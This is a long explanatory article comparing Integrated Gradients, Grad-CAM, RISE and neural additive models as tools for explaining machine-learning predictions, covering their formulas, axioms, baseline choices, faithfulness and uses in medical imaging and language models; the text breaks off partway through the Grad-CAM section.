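# Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, RISE and neural additive models: how they explain a model's predictions and what each can show

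## What the four tools are and what they are asked to explain

Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, RISE and neural additive models are tools for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function fits a set of examples. An image model can have many millions of weights, and reading them doesn't reveal why the model labelled a photograph "cow". Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE take a finished model and a single input, and give each part of the input a number, called an attribution, for how much it mattered to the output. A neural additive model makes the predictions itself, and its structure is simple enough to draw.

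### An image classifier and a loan model

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a cat and a dog as its running example. An image classifier gives the photograph a score for each class it covers, such as "boxer", "tiger cat" or "airliner". A higher score means stronger support for the class. A last step usually converts the scores into probabilities, and an explanation can target either the score or the probability. A user might want to know where the score for "tiger cat" came from.

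Grad-CAM returns a coarse grid (14 by 14 cells for the older networks in that paper), which software enlarges and lays over the photograph as a heatmap. The bright patch covers the cat, but moves to the dog if the user asks about "boxer" instead.

Integrated Gradients gives each pixel a positive or negative number. The numbers add up to the "tiger cat" score for the photograph minus the same score for a reference image, often a plain black one.

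RISE also returns a number for every pixel, but it does so by repeatedly covering random parts of the photograph and recording the score each time. A pixel gets a high number if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) tried this on a photograph of several sheep for which a popular classifier had also predicted "cow". The map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep.

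Neural additive models suit tabular data rather than images, because they need features that are meaningful individually, and a single pixel is not. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) trained one to predict the FICO score, a credit score that US lenders use to judge loan applicants, from the entries in a credit report. The prediction is a sum of contributions, one per entry. The largest contributions to one applicant's high predicted score came from an average account age of 235 months and 0% use of the available revolving credit. Having 57 credit agreements and still owing 68% of the original amount on instalment loans lowered another applicant's predicted score. The model also has one curve per feature, which applies to every applicant. The curve for revolving credit shows the predicted score rising until an applicant uses around 10% of the available credit,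 then falling.

Integrated Gradients would also work on a loan model if the model were an ordinary neural network. The user would have to choose a reference applicant, and the method would give each entry a number relative to that applicant. RISE could in principle blank out entries at random, but its masks darken patches of neighbouring pixels, which have no obvious counterpart in a table. Grad-CAM would not work, because an ordinary network for tables has no image-shaped layer.

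### Gradients, feature maps and models readable by design

When one input number changes by a tiny amount, the score changes slightly. The change in the score divided by the change in the input is the derivative of the score with respect to that input, and the list of derivatives for all the inputs is the gradient. Training a neural network already requires gradients, so the software to compute them is already available.

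A gradient describes only how a model's output responds to small changes in an input, so it can miss the effect of larger ones. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

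A convolutional network, the kind of classifier for which Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM, passes an image through a stack of layers. In each layer, small grids of weights called filters slide across the previous layer's output, and each filter measures how strongly its pattern appears at each position. The resulting grid of activations is a feature map. Filters in early layers respond to edges and colours, while those in late layers respond to something more like parts of objects. Grad-CAM can build a heatmap from feature maps because they preserve position, so the top left of a feature map still corresponds to the top left of the photograph. A saliency map is any set of attributions for an image, drawn as a heatmap over it.

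Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE are post hoc methods, which a user applies after training to a model built for accuracy alone. Integrated Gradients needs access to the model's gradients, and Grad-CAM needs access to both gradients and feature maps. RISE needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on a model available only through a vendor's interface.

The neural additive model is designed to be readable. It belongs to an older family, generalised additive models, which Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *EXPLAINABLE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE (XAI)*, describe as linear models with a function in place of each coefficient. The model passes each feature through its own function, called a shape function, and adds up the results. Agarwal and colleagues call the plotted curves an "exact description" of how the model computes a prediction, which is true of the arithmetic. But Jacovi and Goldberg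 (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. They give the example of attention, a component of language models that many researchers thought was readable until tests cast doubt on it. For an additive model, the open question is whether readers interpret the curves correctly.

Six other methods recur in the evidence as points of comparison:

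- The plain gradient uses the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel as that pixel's attribution.
- Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the image and averages their maps.
- Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the calculation passes back through a ReLU.
- LIME samples variations around the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results.
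- SHAP approximates Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what a feature adds to the output over all the orders in which features could join.

### Four questions

Users bring at least four different questions to these tools, often without noticing which one they have asked.

The gradient shows how the score changes when a feature changes slightly. For the applicant who still owes 68% on instalment loans, it gives the effect of owing 67% instead. In an additive model, the slope of the feature's curve at that point gives the same information.

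Integrated Gradients shows which features account for the difference between a model's output for an input and its output for a reference input. The answer depends on the reference, since an applicant may differ from the average borrower in one respect and from an ideal borrower in another. Even with the same reference, two methods can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole change to the first number, because that number determines the output along the entire path from the reference to the input. Shapley averaging splits the credit equally. They concede that the choice between the two methods is "somewhat subjective". Neural additive models also have a reference. Agarwal and colleagues shift each feature's curve so that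 its average over the training data is zero, so a contribution measures a departure from that average.

RISE hides parts of the input to measure which regions the score depends on. If a model relies on pasture to detect cattle, the region that matters may be the grass and not the cow. People often use Grad-CAM for the same purpose, but it infers importance from gradients and hides nothing. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) recommends that pathologists use Grad-CAM to find where a model focused, Integrated Gradients to find how much each feature contributed, and RISE to test whether a region influences the decision. It also recommends a test like this last one before anyone claims that a region highlighted by Grad-CAM drove the output.

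*What do the data show about the world?* A user may want to know whether paying off a loan would make someone more creditworthy, or whether lowering a patient's blood pressure would save the patient. None of the four tools can answer such questions, though the smooth curves of an additive model are easily misread as answers. In a model of deaths in intensive care, Agarwal and colleagues found that predicted risk dropped a little just past systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. They suspect that doctors begin more aggressive treatment at those levels. A reader who took these drops for a physiological effect would conclude that slightly higher pressure is protective. Attributions require the same caution. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and these can be interpreted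 as causal only under assumptions that users rarely state.

The tools measure different things, so their explanations of the same prediction may differ. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is presumably error, and some arises because the methods define importance differently. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that even within Grad-CAM's family of methods, heatmaps that look alike are not interchangeable.

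### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents what the model does with a particular input. Plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's usage, is how convincing the explanation is to humans, so an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

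Guided backpropagation can produce a crisp, convincing map that carries almost no information about the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map for the same photograph of a bird at each step. The guided-backpropagation map barely changed, even though a network with random weights has lost everything it learned about birds. The map also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model.

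A faithful map can also look wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the snow, and many people would think the map was broken. Selvaraju and colleagues found a similar problem in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The Grad-CAM maps centred on faces and hairstyles, and in the training images 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. The gain fits what the maps suggested, although a better-balanced training set might have helped whatever the maps had shown.

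Training a model to produce more plausible maps does not necessarily make it rely less on shortcuts, as *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found in experiments with planted shortcuts.

The distinction matters legally. A US creditor who refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the text and the purpose of the rules require those reasons to be faithful. They also show that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction of reoffending and its explanation, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

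### Where the tools came from and where people use them

The additive model is the oldest of the four ideas. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani published their book on generalised additive models in 1990, and in 1999 William Potts built some from tiny neural networks that a person had to adjust by hand. Later researchers fitted the curves with large collections of decision trees, and Agarwal and colleagues returned to neural networks in 2020 with modern training methods. Saliency maps for deep image networks date from about 2013, when researchers began to plot plain gradients and to slide grey patches over photographs. Grad-CAM (2016) generalised class activation mapping, which worked only on one network design. Integrated Gradients followed in 2017, and it corresponds to a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley devised in 1974 for sharing a project's cost among its participants. RISE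 followed in 2018.

Grad-CAM is now the most common of the four in medical imaging, according to several reviews. It made up 36 of the 76 uses of explanation methods counted in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*. Of the 127 studies in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 used an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) found it the most frequent family of methods in 32 studies of volumetric scans, few of which measured the quality of the maps. Researchers have also adapted it to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and have no convolutional feature maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that do this and found that most did not fully explain how they had adapted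 the method.

Grad-CAM leads partly because it is faster. Innani and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients and RISE often take hours per pathology slide because the images are so large, so researchers tend to choose Grad-CAM. They still recommend RISE for commercial models whose internals users can't access.

Integrated Gradients is now also used beyond images. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied it to features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a model's internal activity. In the study's linear setting, the attributions correlated modestly (0.256) with the size of the effect of altering each feature, but they did not track the direction of that effect.

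Counts of imaging studies almost inevitably leave out neural additive models, because these models take tabular data as input. Agarwal and colleagues tested theirs on data about credit scores, card fraud, house prices, reoffending and deaths in intensive care. Innani and colleagues do list generalised additive models among those a pathologist could interpret directly when the inputs are quantities such as gland density or the number of dividing cells.

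## Integrated Gradients: summing gradients from a baseline to the input

At x = 2, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of 0, so the plain gradient gives x no credit for the output's rise from 0 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because 2 × 0 is 0. This problem is called saturation, and image classifiers have it too. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted a classifier's score for the correct class while a photograph brightened from black. The score rose early and then barely moved, so the gradient at full brightness carried little information about how the score had risen.

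Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the distance between them. The user chooses the baseline, which here is x = 0. Between 0 and the input at 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

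### The formula and its approximation

For an input x with many features and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the points in between are dimmed copies of the photograph. The factor in front of the integral is the change in feature i, and the integral is the average derivative with respect to that feature over all the copies. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) for the same reason that adding up a car's speed over time gives the distance driven. This property is called completeness.

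Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with the difference in score, and to increase m if the two disagree. For the function above, five steps put the points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of them, so the attribution is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, a fifth too low. With 101 steps it is 0.99. The check takes almost no computation, but it covers only the total, so it can miss errors in individual pixels that cancel out.

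The same paper gives examples of what users can find this way. In a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a given protein, several atoms received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. In a model that sorted questions by the kind of answer they need, the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

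### What each axiom rules out

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the method with axioms, properties that they thought any attribution method should have. They could think of no experiment that would separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. Five axioms do most of the work:

- Sensitivity has two halves. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. A feature that the function ignores must get zero. The first half rules out the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which both fail on saturated functions. The second half rules out an edge detector, which highlights outlines whether or not the model uses them.
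- Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for two networks that give the same output for every input, however different their insides.
- Linearity concerns a model that is a weighted sum of two others. Its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs. A method that rescales every map so that the largest value is 1 fails, because doubling the score leaves the map unchanged.
- Completeness rules out methods whose attributions have no fixed relation to the score. It matters most when people use the score as a number, as with an insurance premium.
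- Symmetry applies when swapping two features never changes the output. If the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions. This rules out any method that always switches on one feature before the other.

Implementation invariance is the least obvious of these. The networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) compute the same function in different ways, and both output 1 at (3, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for both networks. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the score back through the network one layer at a time, give different attributions for the two networks. With those methods, the explanation could change after a model is retrained, even if the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

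### The same function under Shapley averaging

Shapley averaging also satisfies all five axioms, but it divides the credit differently from Integrated Gradients for min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) because the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂.

Shapley averaging gives x₁ and x₂ half the credit each, because it averages over the two orders in which they can switch to their input values. If x₁ switches first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ switches and raises it to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the other order, x₁ gets all of it.

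Both answers are defensible. Only x₁ limits the output, since a slightly larger x₂ would change nothing, but without x₂ the output would have been 0. A drawback of Integrated Gradients is that its attributions can change abruptly. At (2.99, 3) it gives all the credit to x₁, and at (3.01, 3) all of it to x₂, while the Shapley values hardly change. At (3, 3) the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the line from the baseline to the input, so the method gives no attributions. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, proved that kinks of this sort can make the attributions oversensitive to the input in networks with ReLU or maximum functions. If the model's gradient changes smoothly, the attributions can change only so fast.

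The practical argument for Integrated Gradients is that it takes less computation than switching features from baseline to input one at a time and averaging over the possible orders. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, far too many to try every order, and even one randomly sampled order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Switching pixels one at a time also produces intermediate images that mix the photograph with the baseline, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

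### Is Integrated Gradients the only method that satisfies the axioms?

Many paths lead from a baseline to an input, and each defines an attribution method, called a path method. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates this with the product x₁x₂, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). With x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it. A straight line gives 1/2 to each. A path that runs along the horizontal axis and then straight up to (1, 1) gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The total is 1 either way, so completeness doesn't determine how to divide it.

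In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues singled out the straight-line path from the baseline to the input using two claims, neither of which holds as stated. They claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second half of sensitivity, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

The first claim comes from a theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a project. In that setting, the cost never falls when someone demands more, and nobody's share is negative. But a classifier's score may fall when a pixel gets brighter. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem fails without those restrictions, because paths that overshoot and double back also satisfy the four axioms. For the product x₁x₂, a path from (0, 0) to (2, 0), up to (2, 1) and back to (1, 1) gives x₁ an attribution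 of −1 and x₂ an attribution of 2. The total is correct, but x₁ has a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the product. No average of paths that move steadily towards the input could produce this result, and Lundstrom and colleagues argue that the original claim can only have meant such averages.

They fix this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input, no attribution may be negative. With this axiom, the methods that qualify are exactly those that average attributions along monotone paths, where no feature ever moves back towards its baseline value. Shapley averaging is one of these methods.

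The second claim fails because symmetry applies only to features with equal values in both the input and the baseline. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in all others, which gives a method that satisfies the axiom but isn't Integrated Gradients. They call the counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines. They also found a gap in the proof of completeness, which assumed only that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, meets both conditions, but completeness fails for it. Completeness does hold if the function's steepness has an upper limit and the gradient exists along almost all of the path, which is usually true of ordinary networks.

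*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) re-established the uniqueness of Integrated Gradients using other sets of axioms. One result is that Integrated Gradients is the only steady path method that preserves symmetry and does not depend on units, so converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves the attributions unchanged. The other results show that it is unique among attribution methods in general, without assuming a path, but each requires a more specific axiom.

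One such requirement is proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution must be proportional to its value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), where the output is 64, Integrated Gradients gives 16 and 48, which matches the 1 to 3 ratio of the features. Shapley averaging gives 19 and 45. Another result replaces proportionality with a rule that compares features. If one function responds to a feature at least as strongly as a second function responds to a different feature, everywhere between baseline and input, the first feature's attribution per unit of change must be at least as large as the second's. The last result starts from products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the output, because x₁ makes up 100 of the 101 factors, while Shapley averaging gives it half.

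These theorems are sound, but their conclusions depend on which axioms one accepts. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for splitting the return on an investment than for explaining a model. They doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements simultaneously.

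### Choosing a baseline

The axioms hold for any baseline, so they don't help in choosing one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions account for the whole score and not just a difference. Many baselines can meet this condition and still give different attributions. For example, the product x₁x₂ is 6 at (2, 3) and 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 0). From (0, 0), the average derivative with respect to x₁ is 1.5 and x₁ moves by 2, so x₁ gets an attribution of 3, and x₂ also gets 3. From (1, 0), the average derivative is the same but x₁ moves by only 1, so x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets 4.5. Both sets of attributions add up to 6.

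The two baselines correspond to different questions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that having to specify a baseline can be an advantage because it makes the question explicit. But "which pixels made this a dog?" has no obvious point of comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues also say that the baseline should contain no signal. Otherwise, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, then use it as the baseline for explaining an elephant. The attributions would then partly reflect features of the microscope.

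"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a black baseline for images. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for a black pixel with a black baseline, so black pixels get no credit, however much the model relies on them. Sturmfels and colleagues show a map for "killer whale" that leaves out the black parts of the whale. A white baseline would have the same effect on white pixels. A baseline is supposed to represent absent features, which shouldn't get credit, but the formula also treats the black parts of the whale as absent.

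The same problem arises with data other than images. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of all zeros, a blood sugar of 0 would get an attribution of 0, even though it would be fatal. The average of the data is a common alternative for tables and scientific measurements, but it can also be a poor choice. With many variables, the average may be a state that never occurs, and a model trained on real states may behave oddly there.

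### A shift that changes the map but not the model

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested how much explanations depend on how the baseline is specified. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. They adjusted the constants that the first layer adds to its sums to compensate, so all later activations, outputs and gradients stayed the same. Both networks were 98.3% accurate.

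The plain gradient gave identical maps for the two networks. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps, because zero meant black in the first network and white in the second. A baseline set to the lowest pixel value in the data moved with the shift, so the maps matched again.

That fix works only if the shift is the same at every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkerboard pattern to every image, again with constants in the model to compensate. The predictions were unchanged, but a uniform baseline no longer cancelled the shift, and the checkerboard appeared in the attributions. When they replaced the checkerboard with a hand-drawn cat, the cat appeared in the digit classifier's attributions.

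If the user shifts the baseline by the same pattern as the images, the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ don't change and neither do the attributions, so the fault lies in the choice of baseline, not in the integral. But someone who receives a model without knowing how its inputs were prepared won't know what shift to apply. The mistake is also easy to make by accident, because many image models first subtract an average colour from each pixel, after which a baseline of zeros is no longer black. A cat in the attribution map for a digit is easy to spot, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that nobody could check a sound or text model by eye in the same way.

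### Other baselines, other paths and what they cost

Sturmfels and colleagues consider several alternatives to a black baseline, each with a drawback. The image that differs as much as possible from the photograph leaves no pixel at its baseline value, but it contains a lot of information about the photograph and so doesn't represent absence. A blurred copy is closer to what people mean by missing detail, but it gives more attribution to fine texture, because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Random noise isn't tied to one colour, but some of the photograph's pixels will match it by chance and receive no attribution.

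Averaging over many baselines removes such accidents. In the version called expected gradients, the baselines are samples from the training data, and the attributions add up to the model's score for the input minus its average score for those samples. The sum must cover many baselines as well as many points on each path, so it needs more samples to converge. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* reports that expected gradients often assigns too much importance to irrelevant background.

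No single baseline works best for all images and models. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) compared three options by how well the maps agreed with regions that people had marked, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For everyday photographs and one standard classifier, a black baseline scored 0.655, an average of black and white 0.667, and an average of two random images 0.689. The order was reversed for photographs of the retina, where black scored 0.833, black and white 0.824, and the random images 0.791. The retinal sample had only 165 images. Agreement with people measures plausibility, so the figures don't show which baseline best reflects what the models computed.

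The same group changed the path instead of the baseline. Integrated Gradients maps often have scattered bright pixels far from the object. Kapishnikov and colleagues traced part of this noise to stretches of the path where the score hardly changes but individual derivatives are still large. In one example, such a stretch covered roughly the last 70% of the path. The contributions there should cancel out, but the gradients at different points tend to be similar, so the contributions accumulate.

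Their alternative, Guided Integrated Gradients, chooses the path as it goes. At each step it finds the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest derivatives and moves only those towards their final values. This raised the score for everyday photographs from 0.655 to 0.712 but cut the score for retinal images from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points gave 0.696 for photographs and 0.863 for retinal images, both better than the original Integrated Gradients.

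Each step of a guided path depends on the one before, so a computer can't process all the points for one image at the same time, as it can with a straight line. Guided paths still satisfy completeness and implementation invariance. It is doubtful that they satisfy linearity, because the path depends on the model, and the path for a sum of two models may differ from the path for either one. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave that question open.

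Another variant, Blur Integrated Gradients, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so it needs no separate baseline. In the same comparison, it scored 0.662 on the everyday photographs, hardly better than the ordinary method with a black baseline. It did clearly better on a second collection (0.619 against 0.557).

All of these methods run the model on images that resemble nothing in its training data, whether dimmed, blurred or partly filled in.

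### Text, where the path passes through no words

A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated Gradients treats every number in the embedding as a feature, and the user adds up the results for each token. Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline, which doesn't correspond to any word. They justified this by noting that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so they treated all zeros as the extreme case of an unimportant word. In an English-to-German translation, the method mostly attributed "und" to "and" and "morgen" to "morning".

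The points between zero and a real embedding match no word either. A dimmed photograph is still a photograph, but the embedding of "morning" scaled to 40% doesn't represent a word, and a model's response to it may have little to do with how it handles language. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) mention earlier work by Sanyal and Ren that adapted the path to the discrete set of embeddings. Liu and colleagues' own method uses no path. It measures how strongly a small change to each token affects the output, so it has the same weakness as all purely local measures when the output is saturated.

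Some models do have a natural baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a model that learns by filling in hidden tokens, each replaced by a special mask token. The mask's embedding comes to represent "no information at this position", which makes it a meaningful baseline. Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which predict one token after another and have no trained equivalent. Zeros and padding tokens are unfamiliar inputs to these models. Even when a model has a mask token, its training presumably includes only the two ends of the path and not the blends in between.

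*Real Images, Worse Judgments* applied Integrated Gradients to models that take both text and images, with padding tokens and a black image as the baseline. It used only eight steps, well below the 20 originally recommended, and a completeness check would show whether eight are enough. The study then took the absolute value of each attribution and reported each token's share of the total. These shares make it easy to compare text with images, but they don't show whether a token raised or lowered the score, and they no longer add up to the difference in score between the input and the baseline.

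### Neurons and attention inside language models

Integrated Gradients can also be applied to any internal quantity from which the rest of the network computes a score. An early version called conductance keeps the path in the input but follows the gradient through one hidden neuron, so the total attribution splits into a share for each neuron. As the photograph brightens, a neuron's activation may rise and then fall, which makes its path double back. Lundstrom and colleagues note that such paths are therefore useful in practice, even though they undermine the uniqueness claim.

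Researchers also use Integrated Gradients to explain attention weights, which control how much one token draws on another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses it with 64 steps to divide a single attention weight among the earlier components that produced it. The baseline sets all the attention scores to zero, which gives every token the same weight, so the attributions explain why attention is uneven.

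*LIG*, which traces how information flows between tokens within a layer, also has the black-pixel problem. One of its baselines replaces each token's vector with the vector of the token under study. That token is therefore identical to its own baseline, so its calculated influence on itself is zero whatever the layer does. The method must estimate this influence separately, either from a second calculation with a baseline of zeros or from the attention weights.

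Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a baseline that avoids much of the difficulty with words. They wanted to know which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. Each neuron's baseline is its activation in the singular sentence, and the end point is its activation in the plural one. The score is the model's preference for "are" over "is". Both ends of the path are activations that the neuron actually produces, and the comparison isolates grammatical number. This approach needs a matching pair of sentences, which is hard to construct for messier behaviour. Without a pair, Arora and colleagues used a baseline of zero.

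They still preferred another method, RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations that hold at the current input. RelP needs only one backward pass per calculation, while Integrated Gradients took ten, and they cite earlier work that found Integrated Gradients noisy in deep networks. In tests that replaced the activity of all unselected neurons with its average, RelP picked better sets of neurons in almost every setting, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb almost completely.

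## Grad-CAM: weighting feature maps by average gradients

Integrated Gradients divides a score among individual pixels. Grad-CAM aims to measure how much each cell of the feature maps in a late convolutional layer contributed to the score. For one kind of network, this contribution can be calculated exactly.

### Splitting a class score by location

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) studies networks that end in two steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average. For each class, a linear layer then multiplies each average by a class-specific weight and adds up the results.

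Suppose such a network has only two feature maps, with four cells each. One responds to fur and contains (4, 0, 0, 0), and the other responds to wheels and contains (0, 0, 2, 2). Both maps average 1. If the weights for "cat" are 2 for fur and −1 for wheels, the score is 2 − 1 = 1. Applying the weights before averaging gives the same result: the cells become (8, 0, −2, −2), and their average is also 1. So the grid (8, 0, −2, −2) is an exact breakdown of the score by location. Zhou and colleagues called this class activation mapping, or CAM. For a chosen class, the value at row i and column j is

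M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

where Aₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖ is its weight for that class. The average of M over all cells is the class score, apart from a constant that the linear layer may add.

Several popular classifiers at the time ended instead in fully connected layers, which combine all the cells of all the maps. Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers with pooling and retrain the models. This raised the error of VGG, a widely used classifier, from 31.2% to 33.4%. The error of the older AlexNet rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

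Pooling followed by a linear layer has since become common, so CAM often needs no retraining. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) took five trained classifiers and applied each one's linear layer to every cell separately, which gives each cell its own predicted class. In more than 90% of test photographs, at least one cell on the object had the right class. On a collection of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, a model called Swin classified 18.0% of the images correctly, but at least one cell had the correct class in 51.1% of them. Karjauv concludes that averaging often hides evidence that the network has found. That is plausible for small objects, but with dozens of cells, at least one may also have the right class by chance.

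### The Grad-CAM calculation

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a similar map for convolutional networks that don't end in pooling, without changing or retraining them. Grad-CAM has six steps:

1. Run the network on the photograph. Keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the score for the chosen class, before its conversion to a probability.
2. Compute the derivative of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
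3. Average the derivatives over all the cells of a feature map. This average is the map's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together.
5. Set negative cells to zero with a ReLU.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between cells, and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

If y is the score and Z is the number of cells in a map, steps 3 to 5 are

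αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass. It also works for outputs other than class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a model that answers questions about images, asking what colour the fire hydrant in a photograph was. The map for the answer "red" covered the hydrant's lower part, and the map for "yellow" covered its cap.

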